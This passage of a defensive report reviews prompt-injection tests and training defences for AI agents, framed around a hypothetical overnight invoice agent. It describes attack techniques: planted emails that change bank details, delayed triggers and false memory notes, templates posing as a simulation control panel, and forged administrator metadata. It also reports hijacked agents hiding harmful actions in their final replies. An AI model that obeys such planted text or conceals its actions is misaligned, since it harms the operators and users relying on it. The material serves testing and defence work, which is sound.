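Adaptive attackers cause a deeper problem, because the calculation assumes that the trials are a random sample of the attacks the agent will face. If one wording in a million always hijacked the invoice agent, three thousand randomly chosen wordings would almost certainly miss it, and the testers would report a hijack rate below 0.1 per cent. But an attacker who noticed which wordings came close could refine them until one worked, and would then use it every time.

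The bound therefore applies only to attacks like those in the test. A useful report also covers who the attackers were, what they knew, how many attempts and hours they had, and how soon they first succeeded. Nasr and colleagues argue that testing can never prove a defence robust, and that the most testers can do is try hard to break it and fail.

### Testing a job that lasts all night

AgentDojo's longest tasks need 18 tool calls, and Dziemian and colleagues gave the attack one agent turn to succeed. The invoice agent makes more than 2,000 passes through the loop in a night, so its test has to cover several things that these tests leave out.

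The testers should plant the same text early, midway and late in the task, for example in emails 5, 200 and 395. In at least one run, the harness should summarise the conversation after the agent has read the planted text. The testers should also try different places within an email, because in AgentDojo text near the end of a tool's output worked best.

Testers should include attacks that take effect long after the agent reads them. Debenedetti and colleagues noted that an attacker could tell an agent to do nothing until it received a task that came with the tools the attack needed, a case AgentDojo did not cover. For the invoice agent, email 20 could contain an instruction that applies only when a certain supplier's invoice arrives, perhaps in email 350. To test the notes file, testers can plant text on the first night only, carry the notes over and watch the agent for the next four nights.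 They should also write a false entry directly into the notes, so that they can measure the chance that the agent acts on a saved claim separately from the chance that it saves the attacker's claim in the first place. Each new test needs a clean copy of the notes.

Testers have to let each run finish, or they will miss attacks that take effect late. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful only when the harmful action takes effect, and separately records whether an undefended agent proposed it. Operators should keep both counts too, because a harmful proposal shows that the model was hijacked even if the harness blocked the action.

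The mailbox should also contain legitimate requests from outsiders, so that an agent cannot pass by ignoring every request in its mail. AgentDyn, a benchmark that *StepGuard* (2026) uses, includes helpful third-party instructions and longer tasks.

The testers can save time and money by copying the agent's entire state after email 200, including its context window and notes, and starting hundreds of attempts from that point instead of running a full night for each. This catches immediate hijacks but misses most delayed ones, so the testers still need to run some full nights. If thirty full nights passed without a hijack, the true rate could still be as high as 9.5 per cent a night, even against attacks no better than the ones in the test.

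## What published tests show about current agents

Few companies can run thousands of trials themselves, so most will choose a model partly on published results. The results from 2026 vary widely, but they are compatible because the tests used different models and harnesses and counted different things as a success. In a study of software agents, planted instructions hijacked the agent in about a fifth of runs. In a public competition, people attacking agents for prize money succeeded in 3 per cent of attempts. Anthropic reported that professional attackers failed in all 129 scenarios of a browser test.

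### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Dziemian and colleagues published the results of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena in March 2026. The security company Gray Swan ran the competition over three weeks with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved an agent that called tools for work such as shopping or finance, 15 a coding agent, and eight an agent that operated a screen with mouse and keyboard.

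Attack success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants attacked Opus 4.5 successfully at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and Gemini in all 37. Against every model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

Anthropic proposed the competition, and one of its models came first. Favouritism is unlikely to explain this, because the website gave each participant a different set of anonymous names for the models. A model's general ability did not predict its resistance to attacks well. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, both scored around 85 per cent on a test of graduate-level science questions, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often.

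Success rates also varied by setting: attacks worked 4.8 per cent of the time against agents that called tools, 3.1 per cent against agents that operated a screen and 2.5 per cent against coding agents. The researchers built the coding scenarios from real transcripts and suspect that these looked more like the models' safety training. The invoice agent is a tool-calling agent, the type with the highest rate. Not every model followed this pattern, however. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 16.2 per cent when it operated a screen and 8.9 per cent when it called tools.

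### Attacks that the user does not notice

In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final reply, the only part most users read, gave no sign of it. A language model scored each reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria. One was always concealment, and another was sometimes whether the agent had misled the user about its actions.

Because of this requirement, the published rates are lower than the rates at which the models took the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took it in about 16 per cent of attempts, and about 53 per cent of those also passed the check on the reply. Only 24 per cent of Opus 4.5's harmful actions passed that check, which implies that it took the harmful action in about 2 per cent of attempts, four times its published rate. Measured by harmful actions alone, Gemini was about eight times as vulnerable as Opus, compared with 17 times by the published rates.

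Even these figures may be too low, because participants had little reason to submit an attempt for judging if they could see that the reply revealed the attack.

Where a payment cannot be reversed, an honest report arrives too late, and the operator should go by the rate of harmful action.

### Attacks that carried over to other models

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models, plus two that had not taken part. Of these attacks, 2.5 per cent worked on Opus 4.5 and 53 per cent on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba. These rates are higher than in the competition because every replayed attack had already worked at least once.

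The 44 attacks in this set that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus. A company that switches to a cheaper model to handle 400 emails a night may therefore become vulnerable to attacks that already exist.

Some attacks needed only a few changed words to work in a new setting. One participant wrote a template that presented the session as a simulation with its own control panel, so that the planted instructions looked like settings from a higher authority. Versions of it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Planting text that imitated the model's own reasoning had the highest average success rate, 4.3 per cent, but its lead over other techniques was small, and the organisers had switched off extended reasoning in most of the models. Ye and colleagues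 had found the same kind of text effective in their experiments on role confusion.

The replayed attacks had a 16 per cent success rate against Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two added models, compared with 45 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The drop suggests real progress between generations but probably overstates it, because none of the attacks were written for the newer model. Gray Swan has given each developer the attacks on its own models. A developer that trains on them may do well in a later test built from similar attacks without being as resistant to new ones.

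### What the Arena leaves out

The Arena's attackers could see the whole conversation, but each attack had to succeed within one turn of the agent's work. The competition therefore did not test slower attacks, such as a false note that takes effect three nights later or a series of emails that builds up a story.

The organisers also asked developers to switch off any filters they normally ran alongside their models, so the rates describe the models alone, and a product with filters might do better. The organisers judged each attack only once, but in the replays, attacks that had worked on a model often failed on the same model the second time. Some attacks that participants abandoned might likewise have worked on another try.

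The models are also out of date, because Anthropic has since released successors to Opus 4.5, including Opus 4.6, 4.8, 5 and 5.5. The Arena is still useful for showing how attacks spread between models and how much a concealment rule changes the results, but its ranking is not a sound basis for choosing which model to buy in December 2026.

### INFUSE

Nguyen and colleagues published INFUSE, the source of the one-fifth figure, in October 2026. Its agents work in a terminal, typing commands to a computer. The 40 tasks include fixing bugs, organising files and deploying software. The researchers wrote 56 attacks by hand and planted them in places such as file names, configuration files and terminal output. Some attacks are designed to steal passwords or install a malicious package. Others involve something close to an ordinary chore, such as loosening the permissions on a folder or switching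 off the emails that report a scheduled job.

Each run takes place in an isolated container, where the agent's only tool runs one shell command per turn. A language model then reads the record of the run and decides whether the planted text influenced what the agent did. An agent counts as hijacked if it starts to follow the text, even if it never finishes, but not if it only notices or quotes it. A separate program looks for concrete evidence, such as a changed file or a request to the attacker's server.

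Across 19 models and 26,220 runs without added defences, the average attack success rate was 19.6 per cent according to the judge and 15.4 per cent according to the program. The table gives the results for seven of the models as percentages. The last two columns show how many legitimate tasks the agent completed, as assessed by the judge.

| Model | Hijacked, by judge | Hijacked, by program | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack |
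|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41.9 | 36.2 | 92.5 | 69.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 33.8 | 27.1 | 77.5 | 62.6 |
| GPT-5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 92.5 | 94.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6 | 19.6 | 92.5 | 87.8 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 8.4 | 5.6 | 65.0 | 63.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4 | 8.6 | 75.0 | 52.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2 | 11.4 | 62.5 | 42.5 |
| Average of all 19 | 19.6 | 15.4 | 63.2 | 51.3 |

The average gives GPT-3.5 Turbo and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model the same weight as GPT-5.4. It depends heavily on which models the researchers chose, so it is a poor estimate of how often attacks succeed against a current agent. The results for individual models are more informative.

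GPT-5 was hijacked three times as often as the much smaller GPT-5 Nano. GPT-5 often mistook the planted instructions for steps the job required and carried them out along with the user's task. It still completed 94.3 per cent of its legitimate tasks under attack, so a user who checked only whether the work was done would not have noticed the attack. No model explicitly refused in more than 1 per cent of runs.

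Attack success also depended heavily on the task. Averaged across models, attacks succeeded in 51.6 per cent of runs on a technical writing task and 4.6 per cent on an image processing task. The comparison is rough because not every attack or model was tried on every task. Agents were not reliably more careful when the job concerned security, and attacks succeeded in 49.1 per cent of runs on one such task.

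### Why Sonnet 4.6's low score is misleading

Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest hijack rate in INFUSE, at 3.2 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating this as robustness, because the test limited spending to between $1 and $3 per task and Sonnet's runs kept reaching the limit. An agent that is cut off early has less time to complete the user's task or the attacker's.

Two other figures support the warning. The program found evidence of a successful attack in 11.4 per cent of Sonnet's runs, more than three times the judge's rate, though some of those detections may be false because the program can mistake an ordinary command for the attacker's. VentureBeat reports that 50.7 per cent of attempts against Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in Anthropic's own browser test when the company's added safeguards were off. Choosing Sonnet for a browser agent because of its INFUSE score would therefore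 have been a serious mistake.

### How far to trust the judge

INFUSE used GPT-4o mini as the judge, although it was also one of the models under test. Nguyen and colleagues therefore had two other models, from Anthropic and Google, judge 2,996 of the same runs. Each pair of judges agreed on about 94 per cent of them. GPT-4o mini was 2.4 percentage points more lenient towards OpenAI's models than towards the rest, too little to explain the large differences between models.

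Models could agree because they make the same mistake, so three people also labelled a sample of 219 runs without seeing the judges' decisions. GPT-4o mini missed 24 of the 60 hijacks they found and wrongly reported a hijack in 13 of the other 151 runs with a clear label. With those error rates, the formula from Chouldechova and colleagues converts a measured hijack rate of 19.6 per cent to a true rate of about 21 per cent, because the missed hijacks and false alarms nearly cancel out. This estimate is approximate because the researchers deliberately chose almost half the sample from runs on which the judges disagreed.

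The overall average is therefore probably close to right, but the same correction does not work for individual models. For Sonnet 4.6 it would give a rate below zero, which shows that the judge's error rates vary from model to model. A majority vote of the three judges was much more accurate, finding 95 per cent of the hijacks that people had identified. A company that uses a language model to score its own tests could use the same kind of vote at little cost.

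### Moving the attacks to production harnesses

INFUSE's single-tool harness is simpler than the products most programmers use. To see how much this mattered, Nguyen and colleagues replayed 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had ended in a hijack, this time in Claude Code and Codex. The attack worked again in 102 of them, or 22 per cent. The rate ranged from 9 per cent for GPT-5 Nano in Codex to 36 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash in Claude Code.

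The production harness may not account for the whole drop of nearly four-fifths in successful attacks. Some of the attacks may have worked the first time by luck, as the Arena's replays suggest. Some agents also performed badly in the new harness. GPT-4o mini completed only 14 per cent of its legitimate tasks in Codex, and an agent that can't complete those will often fail to carry out an attacker's instructions too.

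GPT-5.4 is a better test, because it still completed 56 per cent of its tasks in Codex. Eight of the 50 attacks that had beaten it in the original, simple harness worked again. This group of attacks had succeeded 15 per cent of the time in that harness, so the replays imply a rate of at least 2.4 per cent in Codex. The rate could be higher because the researchers didn't replay attacks that had failed in the original harness, and some of those might have worked in Codex.

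A company that writes its own harness for the invoice agent can't assume it will get the benefit of Claude Code or Codex. The INFUSE rates may not apply either, because the company's harness will offer a few specific tools instead of a general command line.

### What the developers report

Anthropic publishes attack success rates for several kinds of agent, with and without the safeguards it adds to its products. The table shows figures from 2026.

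| Model | Surface | What the rate measures | Added safeguards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Coding | 200 attempts | Off | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, thinking on | One attempt | Off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, thinking on | One attempt | On | 9.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, thinking on | At least one success in 200 attempts | Off | 78.6% |
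| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, thinking on | At least one success in 200 attempts | On | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May) | Browser, thinking on | One attempt | Off | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, thinking on | One attempt | On | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, thinking off | 129 scenarios | On | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan test, 28 scenarios | Within 15 attempts | Unclear | 5.5% |
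| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Gray Swan test, 28 scenarios | Within 15 attempts | Unclear | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser | Ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios | On | 0% |

The safeguards made far more difference in the browser than in the graphical interface. They cut Opus 4.8's browser rate by a factor of about 60, but cut Opus 4.6's rate for a single attempt in the graphical interface by less than half. Anthropic's browser agent includes the safeguards. For a company that connects the same model to its own harness, the figures with safeguards off are the better starting point, unless it can establish that equivalent protection is running.

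The result in the last row led to The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The result is impressive, but it does not show that the true rate is zero. The change from the previous model was also smaller than the headline suggests, because Opus 4.8 had already scored zero in 129 scenarios with safeguards on and thinking off.

The Gray Swan figures are better evidence that the model itself improved, since the rate fell from 5.5 to 2.0 per cent on the same measure. Shade's very low success rate against Opus 5 also suggests this. The Gray Swan figures must average over more than one series of attempts at each scenario, because a single broken scenario out of 28 would be 3.6 per cent.

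### Opus 5.5 and an exception to its progress

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. Anthropic is more guarded in the system card's summary, where it reports that Opus 5.5 performed similarly to Opus 5 or better on every reported prompt injection test, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

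The exception may concern text that a user pastes into a message. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, a guide for developers, includes "pasted text in user messages" among the subjects on which the model behaves differently from Opus 5. The link is a guess, but such a weakness would matter to the invoice agent. If a clerk pastes a supplier's email into the nightly goal and asks the agent to deal with it first, the supplier's words reach the model under the user's role rather than as tool output. A test that planted hostile text only in the mailbox would miss this route, so the company should also test hostile text in the goal, even if the guess is wrong.

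Opus 5.5 also refused malicious user requests less often than any other model in Anthropic's comparison, though it did at least as well as Opus 5 on prompt injection. The two kinds of resistance evidently do not have to improve together, so a buyer needs separate figures for each.

Smaller models are improving as well. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reported on Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work. A company might well choose such a model to read invoices. Haiku 4.5 was more vulnerable in the Arena than larger Claude models, so the company should check Haiku 5.5's own results rather than rely on those for Opus.

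### Developers without comparable figures

OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 has no figure comparable to Anthropic's. According to VentureBeat, it reports tests only of connectors, which link the model to outside services, against attacks OpenAI already knew. It gives a robustness score, where higher is better. Subtracting that score from 100 would give the rate of successful attacks, but only for known attacks.

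OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), which introduces an automated attacker, reports that the company's latest models had "already saturated" commonly used robustness evaluations. A near-perfect score on one of those tests therefore no longer distinguishes a strong model from a very strong one.

Earlier in the year, VentureBeat had reported that Anthropic was the only developer publishing such numbers. Outside tests provide some figures for other developers' models, such as INFUSE's 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.4 and the Arena's 16 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro on replayed attacks, but both models now have successors.

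None of these figures covers Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the leading models from the three companies in December 2026. The contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that the system card for Fable 5.2 has a section on prompt injection in agents. A company considering any of the three models should ask the developer for the attack success rate on the surface it plans to use, the number of attempts behind that rate, and whether safeguards were on. A result for an older model from the same developer is a poor substitute, because a new release can get worse in one respect while improving in others, as Opus 5.5 did.

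### How the results fit together

Comparing one model's results across several tests resolves much of the apparent contradiction. Opus 4.5 had the best score in the Arena, but strong attacks succeeded far more often in another Gray Swan test, described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| What the rate measures for Claude Opus 4.5 | Result |
|---|---|
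| All attempts in the Arena, with concealment usually required | 0.5% |
| Replays of attacks that had worked on some model in the Arena | 2.5% |
| One strong attack in the other Gray Swan test | 4.7% |
| At least one success in ten attempts in that test | 33.6% |
| Arena scenarios in which anyone succeeded | 35% |
| At least one success in 100 attempts in the other test | 63% |

These rows all describe Opus 4.5, which can look safe or dangerous depending on which row is cited. The Arena's 0.5 per cent includes thousands of early drafts by people who were still learning, whereas the other test began with attacks that were already strong. The last row counts a success if any one of 100 tries works.

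The way a test counts successes explains less of the gap between the Arena and INFUSE. GPT-5 took the harmful action in 1 to 3 per cent of Arena attempts but was hijacked in 26.3 per cent of INFUSE runs. INFUSE's attackers were, if anything, weaker, because the researchers wrote the attacks in advance and did not revise them in response to each model.

The type of work is a more likely cause. The files a terminal agent reads often contain instructions it needs, such as the steps for installing a program, and many of INFUSE's planted requests resemble those steps. GPT-5 tends to treat such requests as part of the job, which would do the most damage in this kind of work. The harness probably contributed too, since many attacks failed when the researchers moved them to Claude Code and Codex. INFUSE also counted partial compliance, while most Arena scenarios required a completed action and a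 reply that hid it. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

The gap between INFUSE's average of 19.6 per cent and Anthropic's zero for Opus 5 in its browser test is easier to explain. INFUSE did not test Opus 5, and many of the 19 models it did test are small or old. Its main results come from agents with no added defences, while Anthropic's browser agent had all of the company's safeguards. The two tests also used different surfaces. The results would conflict only if both described the same model in the same harness, facing the same attacks.

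None of the published tests closely matches the invoice agent's overnight work. The closest is the Arena's tool-calling group, where planted text often arrived in a message or review field, but each attack had only one turn to succeed and the models tested are a year old. The company can use the published figures to rule out models that do badly with safeguards off, but it still has to test the remaining models by sending email 119 to its own copy of the agent.

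## Training models to ignore planted instructions

A company that buys a model for its invoice agent also gets whatever resistance to injection the developer has trained into it. Developers train models to rank sources of instructions by authority, to prefer the answer they would have given without the attack, and to withstand an automated attacker that keeps trying new approaches. This training makes the model less likely to follow the instructions planted in email 119, but it does not limit the damage if the model follows them.

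### Ranking the sources of instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proposed that a model should give most weight to the developer's system message, less to the user and least to tool outputs. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is "aligned", meaning that it fits the aims of the higher-ranked ones, as when a customer asks a car-sales bot to reply in Spanish. It should ignore a "misaligned" instruction, which opposes those aims or is unrelated to them. If it cannot proceed while ignoring the instruction, it should refuse.

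The researchers generated two kinds of training example to teach the model to tell aligned instructions from misaligned ones. For aligned instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into pieces, put the pieces at different ranks and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For misaligned ones, they planted a hostile instruction and trained the model to answer as if the instruction weren't there. This training made GPT-3.5 Turbo much more resistant to attacks, even jailbreaks, which the training had left out, but the model also ignored or refused some harmless requests.

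Wallace and colleagues treated every instruction that arrived through browsing or another tool as misaligned. The invoice agent can't do the same, because its job is to act on payment requests.

A later OpenAI paper has a more flexible rule. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, rank the sources as system, developer, user and tool. The rule starts with the set of all possible responses, *B*₀, and works down the ranking. If *C*ᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of source *i*, then:

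*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if any response is in both sets; otherwise *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁

In other words, each source narrows the choice further, unless its instructions conflict with those above it, in which case the model ignores them.

Read literally, this rule would let the agent obey email 119, because changing the supplier's bank details doesn't conflict with the finance manager's request for a payment for each matching invoice. If the developer's message says never to change bank details on the basis of an email, the two instructions do conflict, and the developer's message takes priority. An operator should therefore write such prohibitions into the highest-ranked message it controls, since without a stated rule there is no conflict for the model to resolve.

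Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini with reinforcement learning on tasks simple enough for a program to score, such as never revealing a PIN. An attacking model revised its messages against the current version of GPT-5 Mini. A model could score well by refusing whenever it saw a password, so the researchers added tasks where the password was not secret and a refusal counted as a failure. Average robustness over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent, and robustness against people who adapted their attacks rose from 63.8 to 88.2 per cent. The trained model did slightly worse in ordinary chat, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71 to 66 per cent.

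A determined attacker can still get past an instruction hierarchy. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025) describes RL-Hammer, an attacking model that succeeded 72 per cent of the time against GPT-5, which has this defence.

The training also depends on the harness labelling text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model that has learned the ranking gives more influence to anything with a privileged label, including an attacker's text that the harness has mislabelled. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a related problem from an Anthropic system card. Training a model to recognise injections in tool results left early versions more likely to follow instructions in text that a user had pasted. This adds some support to the guess that Opus 5.5's weak spot is pasted text. It is also a good reason for the invoice agent's harness to pass every email to the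 model as tool output and never as part of the user's message.

### Preference training

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) presents an open method that trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. In one example, the instruction is to provide a recipe for a dish, and the data is the word "omelette". The researchers plant an unrelated question about the origins of yoga in the data. They use the original model's answer to the recipe request alone as the preferred answer, and its answer to the yoga question alone as the rejected one. Training on thousands of such pairs teaches the model to favour the recipe when the input contains both.

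The method uses an objective called direct preference optimisation. Call the mixed input *x*, the preferred answer *y*₊ and the rejected answer *y*₋. Let π be the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, and π₀ the probability that the original model assigned to it. Training minimises this loss:

loss = −log σ(β log *S* − β log *H*)

where *S* = π(*y*₊ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₊ | *x*) and *H* = π(*y*₋ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₋ | *x*)

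*S* is the factor by which training has changed the probability of the secure answer, and *H* is the same factor for the hijacked answer. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. Before training, *S* and *H* are both 1, so the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the secure answer and halves the probability of the hijacked one, the loss falls to about 0.22 when β is 1. The loss approaches zero as *S* grows relative to *H* but never reaches it, so training can make the hijacked answer very unlikely without ruling it out.

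SecAlign, an earlier version of the method, always put the planted instruction at the end of the data, so models learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In some AgentDojo tasks, that was the user's own request. Llama 3.3 70B completed 59.8 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks before SecAlign training and 6.2 per cent after it. Meta-SecAlign puts about half the planted instructions at the beginning, and the same model completed 84.5 per cent of the tasks after this training. Only Llama 3.3 improved on its score before training. The other models in the study lost one or two percentage points.

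After training, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 1.9 per cent of the time, down from 14.7 per cent. The model also got better at handling instructions as data. When asked to reword commands without carrying them out, it did so correctly 78.9 per cent of the time, up from 19.8 per cent.

Stronger attacks still worked. On a different benchmark, a gradient attack succeeded 47.1 per cent of the time, down from 98.1 per cent without the training. The search attack by Nasr and colleagues worked in nearly every scenario. Chen and colleagues accept that the problem "is not solved", and they did not test attacks spread over several untrusted messages.

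### OpenAI's attacker for Atlas

Meta-SecAlign was trained on simple, fixed attacks, but developers of commercial models have moved towards attackers that learn. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one for Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections. This attacker could send a draft injection to a simulator, which ran the browser agent on it and returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revised and retested the draft several times before settling on a final version.

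OpenAI's automated attacker could see the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders cannot, and OpenAI hoped this would help it find weaknesses before criminals did. Most earlier automated attackers had aimed at simple failures, such as getting an agent to produce a particular phrase or make a single unwanted tool call. OpenAI's attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. In OpenAI's demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but an email in the inbox led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

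OpenAI trained a new version of the browser agent on the attacks and released it to all Atlas users. The announcement is evidence that the attacker found serious flaws, but it doesn't show how well the retraining fixed them, because it gives no attack success rates from before and after. Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning on injections in simulated web pages, rewarding the model for recognising planted instructions and declining to follow them.

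### GPT-Red

In July 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-Red, an attacking model that it built from GPT-5.5 and used to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI gave the training about as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement learning of a main GPT-5 model, and calls it the largest safety training run on record. GPT-Red learned by self-play, meaning that the attacker and the models it attacked trained at the same time. For indirect injection, each round went roughly as follows:

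1. The training system chose a task, a defending model, a harmful goal and a place where the attacker could write, such as the body of one email.
2. GPT-Red usually saw the user's latest message and the original text at that place. It drafted an attack, tried it on the defender, studied the result and revised it before submitting a final version.
3. Automatic checks rejected any attack that broke the rules, for example by altering something an outsider could not reach. GPT-Red received no reward for these.
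4. The system inserted the attack into the defender's work and let the defender continue.
5. GPT-Red earned a reward if the defender carried out the harmful goal. The defender earned one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.
6. Reinforcement learning updated both models.

The defender's reward includes completing the user's task, so the defender cannot score well by refusing everything. OpenAI also found that an attacker trained against a single defender tended to settle on a narrow class of attacks. Training it against many defenders with different weaknesses made it examine each one and vary its attacks.

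OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human attackers using a copy of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of scenarios and the human attackers in 13 per cent. Part of the gap comes from feedback on draft attacks. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it had to write a single attack unaided, but much better when it could test drafts on the target. OpenAI cautions that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider, and people did succeed where Nasr and colleagues' automated search had failed.

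OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on a vending machine that Andon Labs had installed in OpenAI's office. An AI agent ran the machine, talking to customers on Slack, setting prices and ordering stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. Its goals were to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to have the agent order an item costing more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three on the real machine by using fake metadata that made its message appear to come from a trusted administrator. An attacker could try the same trick on the invoice agent by putting a forged note of approval from the finance manager in a supplier's email.

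### What the 0.05 per cent figure measures

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. In these tests the attacker writes a user or developer message that tries to make the model break a higher-ranked rule, such as keeping a PIN secret. The rule is clear, and a program can usually check whether the model followed it. Email 119, by contrast, arrives through a tool during real work and contains a request that an accounts department might legitimately carry out.

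OpenAI had also trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, which had finished its own training against models up to GPT-5.5. Nasr and colleagues titled their paper *The Attacker Moves Second* because a real attacker can study a finished defence, but here the defender was trained after the attacker was finished. The low figure is good evidence that GPT-5.6 learned to resist GPT-Red, but a different attacker using other methods might succeed more often.

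OpenAI's other results are more relevant to the invoice agent:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% succeeded |
| New indirect injections by GPT-Red in Arena scenarios | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Attacks, datasets and a whole field of work kept out of training | Model resisted between just over 50% and 89% |
| Replayed human attacks from the Arena | None succeeded |

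The indirect rate could be up to 80 times the direct one. On material kept out of training, GPT-5.6 failed between 11 and nearly 50 per cent of the time, depending on the test. Those tests are deliberately hard. One set was the stronger half of a collection of GPT-Red's attacks, used after GPT-5.6 had trained on the weaker half. Some of the failures are probably marking errors. The perfect score on human attacks comes from a much easier test, a fixed list of attacks written against older models.

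GPT-Red could alter only one tool response or a few unimportant files in each run, and OpenAI says it had relatively little training on attacks that take several turns. Most of the attacks GPT-5.6 learned to resist were therefore unlike a false note that takes effect three nights later. Even if the 0.05 per cent rate applied to each hostile email, the invoice agent would still have a 39 per cent chance of being hijacked within a year, by the earlier calculation.

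### When a larger set of attacks trains a weaker defence

OpenAI's trouble with narrow attackers is common. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (November 2026) reported on an experiment by researchers at KTH in Sweden, Zhejiang University and the University of Waterloo. They ran two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and the one from *PISmith* (2026), against the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. Both tools train their attackers by reinforcement learning. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks, then tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen.

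| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks on which an attack succeeded | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Test tasks hijacked after retraining, by the most effective new attack | 19 of 40 (47.5%) | 11 of 40 (27.5%) |

The copy trained on more attacks was easier to hijack. The researchers attribute this to attack tools reusing a trick once it works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already complete. Both tools have checks meant to encourage variety, but the checks compare wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy its own by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of near-duplicates learns to recognise a few tricks but remains vulnerable to others.

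The experiment shows that training on the larger collection was less effective than training on the smaller one. It doesn't show that training made the model worse than having none, since both copies had extra training and the researchers picked the 40 test tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them against the original model. The difference of eight tasks out of 40 could be partly due to chance, although the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. The two collections also differed in more than variety, because a different tool wrote each one.

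Damianakis and Psounis cite a more direct comparison, in which researchers added attacks clustered around two templates to a model's training. Attacks from an unfamiliar family then succeeded 30.7 per cent of the time, up from 25.7 per cent, so the extra training did harm in that case. They also describe a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general adaptive attacker in 60 per cent of scenarios, but in only 36 per cent when the attacker was limited to one technique, imitating the structure of a conversation. The general attacker had evidently not made full use of that technique, so a model trained on its attacks would have learned little about resisting it.

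The researchers in Zorz's report built PIPETTE to correct this. It sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attack tool an extra reward for using a new one. It also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request before taking it. After this training, ready-made attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, and the retrained Qwen3-4B completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original. Attackers who could revise their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to four of the 40 difficult tasks.

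A buyer should therefore ask a developer how many techniques its training attacks covered. "Thousands of successful attacks" may be a few attacks, reworded.

### Can training be enough?

In its announcement of the Atlas attacker, OpenAI says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company compares injection to online scams, which people have never eliminated but can make harder and more expensive to carry out. It wants users to trust an agent as they would a competent colleague who knows about security. Anthropic also presents falling attack success rates as progress towards agents that can do valuable work without significant risk, but in 2025 it wrote that a 1 per cent rate for its browser agent "still represents meaningful risk".

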